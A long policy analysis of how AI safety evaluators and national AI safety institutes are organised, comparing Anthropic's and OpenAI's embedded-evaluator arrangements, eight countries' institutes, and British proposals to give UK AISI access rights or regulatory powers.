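In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let private organisations embed evaluators with them, a kind of access that governments have rarely had. These evaluators work with a developer over a longer period, instead of receiving a finished model shortly before launch, so they can study how the company uses AI internally. UK AISI's directors see some of the most serious risks in this internal use.

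Anthropic described its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In mid-November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR and three other organisations. The terms differ in several ways:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
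|---|---|---|
| Who has embedded access | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Extent of access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Control over publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delays | No stated right to delay METR's reports | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
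| Other evaluators | Less access and more limited rights to publish | Not part of this arrangement |

Anthropic's terms look better for finding something unexpected, because a person with an employee's access can follow a lead that nobody foresaw when signing the agreement, which is harder to do within an agreed scope. The advantage of OpenAI's approach is that four organisations with different methods are less likely to share a blind spot, and the company would find it more awkward to fall out with all of them than with one.

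Neither company can simply suppress a report it dislikes. METR soon used that freedom. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said publicly that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

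Anthropic, the company under review, decided what to redact from the same assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was studying. But readers now have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the best evidence for it.

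Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily access, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR can publish a warning, but no agency with that power backs it.

These arrangements are about as voluntary as UK AISI's. The companies chose to make them, and private evaluators cannot make a company continue. Private evaluators also do not replace government testers, since they normally lack the classified intelligence that a national institute can use, such as information about which criminals or foreign states are trying to misuse a model.

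Better contracts could make a developer's consent somewhat more dependable. The developer could promise several months' notice before ending an evaluator's access, and let the evaluator state publicly how much evidence the developer had removed from a report. The evaluator still could not compel access.

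## How other countries divide research, standards and enforcement

An evaluator who depends on a contract cannot insist on access, but a government can give another public body the power to require it. Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore, India, Australia, France and Germany all have a national AI safety institute, and none lets its institute fine a developer or forbid a release. The countries differ in which body, if any, holds those powers and in how closely the institute works with it.

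Japan's institute works alongside a law that mainly promotes AI, while South Korea's works alongside a binding AI law. Canada, Singapore, India and Australia have institutes but no general AI statute, and the French and German institutes work under EU law. The table shows who would do what if each institute found, as in the cyberattack example, that an unreleased model lets people of ordinary skill break into company networks.

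| Country | Who researches | Who writes formal standards | Who can issue an order | What happens after the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | An institute inside a government IT agency | Japanese Industrial Standards Committee | Nobody under the AI law; sector regulators under other laws | The government can investigate and advise the developer |
| South Korea | An institute inside a state-funded laboratory | Korean Agency for Technology and Standards | The science minister | The minister can order a correction if the developer has broken the AI law |
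| Canada | An institute in the industry department, with outside researchers | Standards Council of Canada and the bodies it accredits | Sector regulators | The institute advises, and the developer decides |
| Singapore | A university centre | Enterprise Singapore | Sector regulators | The institute advises, and the developer decides |
| India | A network of universities and research bodies | Bureau of Indian Standards | The IT ministry for online content; sector regulators | The institute advises the ministry, which has no general power over releases |
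| Australia | An institute in the industry department | Standards Australia | Existing regulators, including the online safety commissioner | The institute alerts regulators, which can act if an existing law applies |
| France | Four public bodies working together | AFNOR | The EU AI Office for models; national authorities for most other AI systems | The government can alert the AI Office |
| Germany | Two federal agencies working together | DIN | The EU AI Office for models; the Federal Network Agency and others for most other AI systems | The government had set no fixed route when the institute opened |

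In all eight countries, the formal standards body is separate from the institute. The institutes contribute test methods and research but do not make the final decision on standards. The countries differ much more in their arrangements for issuing orders.

### Japan: a duty to cooperate without a penalty

Japan's AI Promotion Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025. It created a headquarters of cabinet ministers, chaired by the prime minister, to draw up a national plan for AI. The act contains no fines, does not require approval before an AI system is released, and gives Japan's AI safety institute no powers over companies. The institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency. That September, it published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

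Two articles of the act are relevant to safety. Article 16 requires the government to analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to give companies guidance and advice based on what it learns. Article 7 requires companies to cooperate with the government's measures, but the act sets no penalty for refusing, so in practice cooperation is voluntary.

The duty may still have some force. A large Japanese company that deals with ministries regularly would probably not want to be known for ignoring a ministry, but a foreign developer with few staff in Japan has less reason to care. In January 2026, after users of the Grok chatbot made sexualised images of real people, Japan's Cabinet Office asked the platform X to make improvements. Officials could say they were considering legal measures, but the AI Promotion Act itself gave them no power stronger than making such a request.

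In the cyberattack example, Japan's system would work well if the developer was willing to listen. The institute could explain the weakness, and ministers could support its advice. If the developer released the model anyway, the government would have to look for a power in another law.

### South Korea: an institute written into a binding law

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, both promotes and regulates AI. The country's AI safety institute had opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. Article 12 of the act gives the institute a legal basis and lists its tasks. These include analysing risks, researching evaluation methods, working on safety technology and standards, and cooperating with other countries, but none of these gives it power over companies.

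The institute also has the task of supporting work under Article 32, the act's rule for the most powerful AI systems, and this brings it close to regulation. A developer covered by the article must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life cycle, and set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must submit the results of both to the science minister.

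A South Korean decree limits the rule to systems trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The system must also use the most advanced technology and be able to affect people's lives, safety or basic rights broadly and seriously. When the act took effect, officials said that no model yet met all these conditions, so its duties for frontier developers did not yet apply to anyone.

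Other duties apply regardless of how much computing power went into the model. The act treats AI for hiring, lending and medical care, among other uses, as "high-impact". The biased hiring tool would fall into this category, so the company behind it would need a risk management plan, human oversight and records of the steps it had taken.

The science minister enforces the act. If the developer in the cyberattack example were covered by Article 32, the minister could respond in four steps:

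1. Establish a reason to suspect a breach, for example a complaint or a poor safety report.
2. Demand documents, or send officials to inspect the company's premises and records.
3. Order the developer to stop or correct the breach.
4. Fine the developer up to 30 million won, about $20,000, if it ignores the order.

To issue an order, the minister would have to conclude that the developer had not properly assessed or reduced the risk. The institute's finding would not be enough by itself, because a model can be dangerous even if its developer did everything the law required. A good test would help to prove that the developer had fallen short, particularly if the institute found an ability in a few days that the developer's own report had missed.

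Under the act, the minister can fine a developer for failing to assess a risk only after the developer has ignored an order. The minister can fine companies without a prior order for lesser faults, such as failing to tell users that a service relies on generative AI or failing to appoint a required local representative.

The maximum fine is tiny for a frontier developer, so the minister's order probably matters more. The EU's maximum for a developer with revenue of $50 billion is about 75,000 times as large. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year, with no fines before January 2027.

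South Korea had already shown that it could act faster through an older regulator, its data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission. In February 2025 the commission raised concerns about how the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek handled personal data. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea less than a month after the app became famous, and restored them in April. Formally the company followed a recommendation, but the commission can fine companies up to 3% of their revenue. The commission could act because the problem concerned personal data, and it would not have had this power over a chatbot that handled data properly but helped users commit burglary.

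South Korea's institute cannot give orders, and its staff work in a research laboratory, not in the ministry. However, the minister who operates the institute also receives developers' safety reports and decides whether to order changes. Article 12 does not explain what "support" for Article 32 involves, so the institute's role in regulation is unclear. It might help companies by advising them on how to test their models, or it might read their reports for the minister, in which case its opinion could start an investigation.

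The institute can also influence what the law requires. Article 32 leaves the minister to specify how developers should carry out their duties, and the institute's research on evaluation is an obvious basis for those details. A developer could therefore have to follow a test method that the institute devised or face an order from the minister. Research and regulation would still be separate, but that may not reassure a developer deciding what to tell the institute. Article 12 also does not settle whether the institute may pass on what it learns in confidence.

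### Four countries without a general AI law

Canada nearly had both an institute and a regulator. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill, would have regulated high-impact AI systems, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue for the most serious offences. In November 2024, while Parliament was still considering the bill, the government opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute with C$50 million over five years. The bill lapsed two months later when the prime minister suspended Parliament, but the institute stayed open.

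An institute is much easier to create than a regulator. A minister can usually set one up with existing money, and few companies will object to a laboratory they don't have to obey. A regulator needs a statute, which takes years and gives opponents many chances to stop it. So many countries have the institute without the law probably more for this reason than because they judged research alone to be enough.

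Canada's institute is part of the federal industry department. It funds independent research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and works on government priorities with the National Research Council. If the institute found the weakness in the cyberattack example, it could warn the developer and the government's cybersecurity experts. Health Canada can order the recall of a dangerous medical device, including one that uses AI, but no Canadian regulator has a similar general power over frontier models.

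Australia also moved away from a general law. In 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, including testing and human oversight. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead, and the government announced an AI safety institute at about the same time. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, counts the institute among those established by September 2026.

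Australia's institute is supposed to test models and advise regulators, who can act on its findings. The online safety commissioner, for instance, can enforce rules that protect children from harmful chatbot conversations, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The institute could show the commissioner how easily a chatbot's protections fail. But if it found that a model was good at breaking into networks, it would have no equally obvious regulator to tell.

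India's government briefly tried something close to licensing. On 1 March 2024 the IT ministry told online platforms to get its explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to the public. After companies protested, the ministry dropped this demand within about two weeks. It had never said how unreliable a model had to be to need permission, or how a company could show that its model was good enough, and nobody in the government had a test that could have settled either question.

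India announced its safety institute in January 2025. It works through a network of universities and research bodies instead of one large laboratory, which lets it use existing experts but may make it slower to test a model in the week before a launch. Guidelines from November 2025 gave the institute a role in advising the government and recommended against a general AI law for now. The government's strongest powers still concern content, and using them to remove a fake video doesn't change the model that made it. Since February 2026, online platforms have usually had three hours to remove unlawful material after an official order.

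Singapore has kept research furthest from government, basing its institute at the Digital Trust Centre of Nanyang Technological University. Most practical guidance comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which develops the digital industry and regulates telecoms and media. The authority created AI Verify, a set of testing tools that companies can use on their own systems, and has written voluntary frameworks for generative AI and AI agents.

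This arrangement suits a small country whose businesses mostly buy their models from abroad. A bank in Singapore can use the tools to check a system before adopting it, and the Monetary Authority can hold the bank responsible for the result. Singapore has little direct power over the overseas developer, and it probably has more influence as a respected tester and an attractive market than it would as a regulator acting alone.

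### France: testers outside the enforcement chain

The EU AI Office already regulates frontier models, so France and Germany did not need to decide who should. A national institute can still advise its own government on national security, which EU law leaves to the member states. It can also examine dangers that concern one country more than the whole EU market.

France announced its institute, INESIA, in January 2025. It brings together four existing organisations without creating a new legal body: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a team of data scientists who help regulators investigate digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer INESIA together.

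INESIA has no regulatory role, but one of its members, ANSSI, oversees the cybersecurity of critical organisations, and another, PEReN, exists to help enforcers. The government's 2025 plan for applying the AI Act gave the main national roles to other bodies, chiefly the consumer protection directorate, which would coordinate the work, and the data protection authority. A developer that shared a secret with INESIA would therefore not be giving it directly to the coordinator of French AI enforcement.

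### Germany: a regulator's staff inside the institute

Germany's National Security Council, chaired by the chancellor, decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). The decision came more than two years after Germany endorsed an international statement in Seoul supporting such institutes (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). The digital and interior ministries jointly set up the institute, which formally opened in Berlin on 31 August (Invest in Berlin, *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute*, 2026).

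Germany's institute is "virtual" for now and draws on two agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, unrelated to the British standards body with the same initials) covers security. The Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), best known for regulating electricity, gas, telecoms, post and railways, covers safety.

Germany's institute is to assess advanced models, advise the government and develop shared standards with partners abroad, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that it is also to examine laws for use in a crisis. This task could prove important, because even an institute that cannot give companies orders can tell ministers which powers they would lack in an emergency.

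The German government published no budget or staff numbers at the launch. The digital industry association Bitkom wanted at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). This proposal is similar to what the British institute receives.

#### What the Federal Network Agency can do

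While the German government was preparing the institute, parliament gave the network agency, one of the institute's two parent agencies, a large new enforcement job. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), which applies the EU AI Act in Germany, makes the network agency the responsible authority unless the law names another. For example, the financial regulator oversees AI in banking and insurance, and the authorities that already check medical devices and machinery also check the AI in them.

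The agency can demand documents, inspect businesses, order a company to correct a fault and have a product withdrawn. It can also carry out some checks remotely, through the programming interfaces that a company's customers use. Breaking the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The German law caps the fine for withholding certain documents or logs from a regulator at €50,000, which may be too low to deter a company with something to hide.

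For AI used in policing, border control, the courts and elections, the law creates a three-member chamber within the agency. The chamber takes no instructions from anyone and reports to parliament every year. This makes it independent of ministers, but it is hardly separate from the rest of the agency because its members are the agency's president and vice-presidents.

The agency must also promote AI by advising start-ups and running at least one "sandbox", a supervised setting in which companies can try out new systems. It contributes to technical standards as well. With its work for the institute, this one German agency now takes part in promotion, safety research, standards and regulation.

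The law also has a small licensing system alongside its sandbox rules. A company that wants to test a high-risk AI system in real conditions before selling it must submit a plan to the responsible authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the law treats the test as approved. This protects companies from a slow regulator, but if the authority is overworked, a test could be approved without anyone having read the plan.

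#### Whether a developer can speak freely

Pralle and colleagues see a danger in the institute's ties to its parent agencies. A developer might confidentially tell the institute about a weakness, and the network agency might then use the information to ask the European Commission to act against the developer. If developers expect this, they will share less. Pralle and colleagues note that the cybersecurity office has its own enforcement powers in information security, so the problem applies to both halves of the institute.

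The implementing law does little to remove it. Section 9 lets the authorities exchange trade secrets where strictly necessary for their work under the AI Act, and use them in proceedings. Neither this section nor the next, which also deals with cooperation, mentions the institute. If an official of the network agency learned about a weak safeguard while working for the institute, the official would need to know whether the agency was now treated as knowing about it too. A developer's lawyers would want a written answer to that question before the test.

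Bundesgesetzblatt's text applies to AI systems, but the EU AI Office oversees frontier models and most systems that developers build on their own models. The network agency would therefore rarely be able to order OpenAI or Anthropic to change anything. Otherwise, it could only ask the Commission to act, and the Commission would still have to follow its own procedure.

It would have much more direct power over a company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model, once the EU's rules for such tools apply in December 2027. But hiring tools may fall outside the institute's work. Bitkom wants the institute to study only new, systemic risks to German security and sovereignty, and argues that other bodies already handle employment, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics competently. According to Wählisch, researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want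 a much wider remit, including AI at work and in healthcare.

The institute's remit affects the choice of structure. If it studied only frontier models, it would seldom examine a product that the network agency could ban. With the wider remit, the agency's staff might test a hiring tool for the institute one month and investigate the tool's vendor the next. The government has said it will expand the institute's subjects in a second phase, so developers cannot assume that the overlap between research and enforcement will stay small.

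Germany's cybersecurity office has said that the institute will not regulate or supervise the market. That promise limits the institute but leaves open what the network agency may do with the information. Pralle and colleagues suggest letting the institute share only general findings with the two agencies, and no confidential information about a particular developer that could be used for regulation.

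This would make it safer for developers to be candid, but it would sometimes have a serious drawback. In the cyberattack example, the institute could tell the regulator that some new models help people break into networks, but it could not identify the one due for release in three weeks. An exception for serious and immediate danger would solve this. If the government wrote the exception down in advance, developers would at least know when their secrets might reach a regulator.

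#### The case for keeping them close

Close ties also have advantages. Germany has few people who can test a frontier model, and two separate teams would compete for them. In its statement on the draft implementing law, the cybersecurity office welcomed close links between the network agency's enforcement and its own technical expertise (BSI, 2026). The researchers who first proposed a German institute also wanted it connected to both agencies. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, one of them, Kevin Baum, warned against creating "another centre" and adding to fragmentation.

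Industry's preference for separation deserves some suspicion but should not be dismissed. Bitkom represents digital companies, and Lobbyregister's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026) records that OpenAI lobbied for a German institute. A developer gains from a tester that cannot punish it. As Wählisch points out, companies can mention government testing in their reports without revealing what the testers found or whether they were satisfied with the company's response. But Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) is right that the government needs to know more about what frontier models can do, and it will not find out if developers do not take part.

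Pralle and colleagues propose turning the institute into a limited company owned entirely by the federal government. Germany did this with SPRIND, its agency for funding high-risk innovation. By law, SPRIND can pay above normal public salaries where there are compelling reasons, and it has flexibility over 30% of its annual federal funding, including the right to carry the money into later years. Similar terms would help the institute compete with AI companies for staff and let it change its research plans within months.

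A company would also have its own staff and files, which would make it easier to keep confidential test results from the network agency. It would not be independent of ministers, because the government, as the only shareholder, would appoint the director and could issue instructions. An institute can easily be independent of a regulator but not of politicians, though participants in the German debate sometimes treat the two as one question.

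#### From a finding to an order

Wählisch asks which authority could demand corrective action if the institute found a serious threat, and when the institute would have to involve the two German agencies or the AI Office. Under existing laws, the network agency could refer a dangerous model to the Commission, and the cybersecurity office could help likely victims protect themselves. The cybersecurity office can also name insecure products in public warnings.

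That last power is stronger than ordinary advice. In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the office warned people against using antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The warning didn't ban the software, but it gave many customers an official reason to switch. Kaspersky challenged the warning in court and lost in two urgent proceedings. It is uncertain whether the same power would cover an AI model with weak safeguards, because the law was written with security flaws in IT products in mind.

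Each route has a different threshold and audience. A referral to Brussels could eventually lead to an order but might take weeks, while a public warning could come the same day but might alert criminals as well as customers. When the institute opened, the government had not said who would have to choose between them when the release is three weeks away.

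## Whether the institute should be given powers

Germany opened its institute without deciding who should act on a serious finding. Britain has argued about this for much longer, and its government once planned to settle part of it by law.

### The bill that never came

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The Guardian later reported that ministers had planned a short bill to require companies to hand over large language models to the institute for testing.

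Ministers then delayed the bill because they worried that early rules would put off AI companies and wanted to stay close to the Trump administration. By June 2025 they were planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which tied a narrow testing rule to a bitter dispute between AI companies and the creative industries. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, thought a draft could appear by April or May 2026 if a consultation began in late October, according to MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026*. No draft had appeared by the end of May.

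On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a testing law outright. He told the BBC that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, so Britain could lose access to new models if it passed one (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He said such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

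His government had nevertheless asked Parliament for a narrower power seven weeks earlier, on 19 October, when it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and stopping them from recurring. Consultation and secondary legislation would follow.

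Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test the model or make the developer test it, and penalise a refusal. Smith opposes the clause and says the government introduced it too late for proper scrutiny.

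The secondary legislation will determine which account is more accurate. On either account, the power depends on essential services using the model, so it would probably not cover an unreleased one. But the clause is hard to reconcile with the view that one country cannot regulate foreign developers.

### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the case for going further in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November. Seven of its eleven members are MPs from Labour, the governing party. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the inquiry had opened five weeks earlier with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of four large developers responded to them, and UK AISI appeared last, alongside officials.

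The committee admires the institute but complains that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The access dispute in September had just shown the first problem. The table lists the committee's ten gaps in order, with a rating of how far a body with only a research mandate could close each one.

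| Gap | Could research close it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| I. No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Partly | Researchers can estimate a risk, but elected politicians should decide how much of it the public must accept |
| II. No statutory powers of access to models | Not at all | A good reputation can win access, but the developer can still refuse |
| III. No independent verification of safety claims | Partly | The institute can check models it receives, but cannot demand the evidence behind a claim |
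| IV. Weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment | Partly | The institute can design controls and publish them, but companies may ignore them |
| V. No evidence of safety required before release | Partly | Research can show what good evidence looks like, but cannot make a company wait for it |
| VI. No mandatory incident reporting | Not at all | A voluntary scheme would collect some reports and miss companies that preferred silence |
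| VII. No power to restrict or halt deployment | Not at all | A warning leaves the decision with the developer |
| VIII. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Partly | Testers can study a model with its safeguards removed, but cannot delay publication of its weights |
| IX. Inadequate liability and redress | Not at all | A test result may help a victim prove a case, but cannot create a right to compensation |
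| X. Too little protection for whistleblowers | Not at all | The institute can listen in confidence, but cannot stop an employer from dismissing someone |

Research would not completely close any of the gaps, partly because the committee defined several of them as the absence of a law. The institute would have looked more useful if the committee had instead listed what governments do not yet understand about AI.

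The gaps also call for different remedies. Parliament could protect whistleblowers and improve victims' rights without creating an AI regulator, because employment tribunals and ordinary courts could apply the new rules. But someone would have to receive incident reports and chase companies that send none, and someone would have to give the order to halt a deployment. A person could therefore accept that all ten gaps exist and still think that the institute should have no powers.

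The committee thinks no single approach will be enough. It suggests Britain may need five together: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal offences for misuse, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious of the domestic measures. British workplace safety law has imposed a broad duty on employers since 1974. Such a duty stays useful for longer than a fixed test because it covers dangers nobody had thought of when Parliament passed it. However, a developer may not learn exactly what the duty required until a court decides.

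Some parliamentarians want to deal with gap VII first. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers have called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. In March 2026, MPs from several parties proposed an amendment that would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or models running in them. Such a power could work against a model running in Britain but not one in Virginia, although the government might be able to block British users from reaching it.

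### Keep the institute advisory

Reynolds holds that the institute should keep testing by consent while existing regulators handle AI in their own fields. The strongest evidence for this position is that Britain depends on models made elsewhere. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, describes the institute's early access as a form of patronage that depends on American companies and perhaps on their government too, and wants Britain to make more of its soft power. A British order would not remove that dependence. If the American government told a company to withhold a model and the British government told it to hand the model over, most American companies would obey the American government.

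Figures that Smith takes from GovAI give some support to the fear of losing access. Developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so data protection, the cost of a launch or commercial choice must explain most of its 7%. If the AI Act accounted for the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it would have affected 4% of releases. That would be a real loss, particularly for defenders who need the newest model to find software flaws, but far smaller than losing access altogether.

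Some people who want an advisory institute do not oppose legislation. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes an independent, technical body outside any department, which would develop tests, promote international standards and support outside assessors. The paper says firmly that this body should not become a regulator, but it also discusses a narrow AI safety bill.

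Before the 2024 election, Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, called relying on existing regulators the right approach but said the next government should "stand ready to legislate quickly" if they lacked the powers they needed, Computer Weekly reported. He also worried that developers could outspend regulators. Judging by the ten gaps, regulators do lack the powers they need. No existing regulator can make a developer fix a model before release if it helps people break into networks.

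### Make the institute the regulator

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, proposed in 2025 that UK AISI become an independent regulator with the power to enforce safety standards for frontier models. The proposal is attractive because the institute already employs people who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. A new agency would have to recruit from the same small pool, which might take its first two years.

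ControlAI says the government had already promised to move the institute from an advisory to a statutory footing. But a statutory body does not have to be a regulator. South Korea's institute, for example, has its tasks set out in an act but cannot give orders.

The proposal also placed the new regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which no longer exists. In September ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). The institute is now in the Cabinet Office, which is a good place to advise the prime minister but a poor one to regulate from. A company that received an order would suspect political motives, and so would its competitors if it received none. Parliament would have to move the institute out of the Cabinet Office before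 giving it regulatory powers.

The EU AI Office already combines testing with enforcement, which should shorten the time between a finding and an order. Critics of combining the two mainly fear that developers would tell a regulator less and that its staff would spend much of their time on procedure.

ControlAI has since drafted a more drastic measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that such bills very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time.

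### Create a separate regulator

In a July report summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes leaving UK AISI as it is and adding a regulator alongside it. The regulator could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when it identified harm. The report praises UK AISI's technical ability but finds it "disconnected from regulatory action", so that identifying a risk does not lead to anyone preventing it.

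Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a new oversight body, but one that would cover the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. That would include the biased hiring tool, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute's plan is aimed at the developers whose models UK AISI tests. The two bodies would need different staff. A regulator for hiring tools needs lawyers who know equality law and statisticians with data from hundreds of employers, and few of them will need to break into a simulated network. If a government created one body for both jobs, it might focus entirely on frontier models or neglect them.

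The business committee leans the same way. It describes UK AISI as "not a regulator" and says that decisions about acceptable risk rest with a government accountable to Parliament and informed by research. The best argument for separation is that testers report what they found and someone whom MPs can question decides how to respond.

Keeping the institute separate from the regulator takes extra time, because the regulator has to check the institute's test before acting on it. A rule on when the regulator may rely on the institute's findings would shorten this step. But if those findings go straight to the regulator, developers may become guarded with the institute, as critics fear will happen in Germany.

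### Give it a right of access and nothing else

Under a proposal similar to the lapsed bill, developers would have to submit their models to the institute for testing, but the institute could not block a release. Of all the proposals, this one interferes least with companies, since a four-day test need not delay a launch. It would close gap II completely and help with verification, pre-release evidence and irreversible releases.

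Much would depend on how the law defined "access". The institute could not adequately measure what a model can do by testing only the version that customers will use. It would need a version with the safeguards off, enough computing power to run it, and a fixed number of days before the launch. The EU wrote such details into a regulation, and even a short British bill would have needed them.

A right also needs a penalty for those who refuse to comply. A court could impose the penalty at the institute's request, so that the institute would not be judging its own case.

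The drawback in the cyberattack example is that the company can hand over the model and still release it after the institute finds the weakness. The institute could at least publish its result, and customers, insurers and ministers might respond. Ritchie sees the lack of any power to respond to a serious risk as just as grave a failing as the lack of access. A right of access alone would not provide that power.

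### Would powers destroy candour and drive away staff?

Opponents of a stronger institute often say that powers would cost it the trust of developers and the loyalty of its staff. This is really four claims:

1. Developers now tell the institute useful things that they could keep to themselves.
2. They would stop if the institute could punish them.
3. The lost candour would be worth more than anything the powers obtained.
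4. Good technical staff would leave a regulator, or never join one.

Decent evidence supports the first claim. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, which would have been harder without information from companies. But cooperation has been uneven, as the September dispute showed.

Aviation offers the best evidence for the second claim, that people speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them. In 1975 the FAA set up a scheme for pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. Pilots distrusted it, because the FAA could suspend their licences. The following year the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the collection of reports and began removing names before passing on the lessons. The scheme now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

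The same scheme shows that people can still report problems candidly when a powerful regulator is closely involved. The FAA kept all its powers but agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, except where they concerned accidents or crimes. It also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the pilot reported it promptly. A British regulator could make a similar promise about weaknesses that a developer disclosed and repaired. The comparison is limited, however, because pilots fear losing their careers, while a developer may fear losing a launch worth billions, which no amnesty would protect.

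The third claim compares voluntary and compulsory systems, and the institute could learn more under either. Suppose there are 100 new models, each with one serious weakness that its developer knows about. Under a voluntary system, developers submit 80 of the models and disclose 70% of their weaknesses, so the institute hears of 56. Under a compulsory system, it receives all 100 models, but wary lawyers cut disclosure to 50%, so it hears of 50. The critics would be right if these invented figures held.

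Now suppose that developers withhold their worst models, and that the 20 withheld models have three weaknesses each, bringing the total to 140. The voluntary system still reveals 56 weaknesses, or 40%, while the compulsory one reveals 70, or half. The critics' conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that withheld models are much like the others. That seems unlikely, since a company with an embarrassing model has the most reason to withhold it. Testers also find weaknesses that nobody told them about, but only in models they have.

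Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has brought top technical people into government on lower pay than companies offer. Those people might dislike a job full of hearings and legal letters. Former regulators may also have to wait before they can work for a company they oversaw, which would matter a great deal to an engineer who planned to stay only two years.

Powers could also help the institute attract staff. Some people join a public body because they want their findings to change something. A regulator can also charge the industry for its own costs, as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority does, and could use the money to pay staff more. The fourth claim is plausible for some staff but unproven for the rest. It is also mainly an argument against turning the whole institute into a regulator, since a court-enforced right of access would hardly change testers' daily work.

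So the candour argument is strongest against ControlAI's plan, weaker against a separate regulator with a firm rule on confidential disclosures, and very weak against a right of access.

### A duty to answer

American accident investigation is one model for giving advice more weight without giving the adviser power over the industry. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents, works out the causes and recommends changes. It cannot make rules, ground aircraft or fine airlines.

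When the National Transportation Safety Board sends the transportation secretary a recommendation, federal law requires the secretary to reply in writing within 90 days. The secretary must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and must give a timetable for any part it will adopt and reasons for rejecting the rest. The public can read the reply.

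The board has long reported that recipients accept more than 80% of its recommendations. Those recipients include airlines, railways, states and manufacturers as well as the department, and most of them have no legal deadline for answering, so the figure does not prove that the duty to answer leads to acceptance. A board can also raise its acceptance rate by leaving out recommendations it expects recipients to reject.

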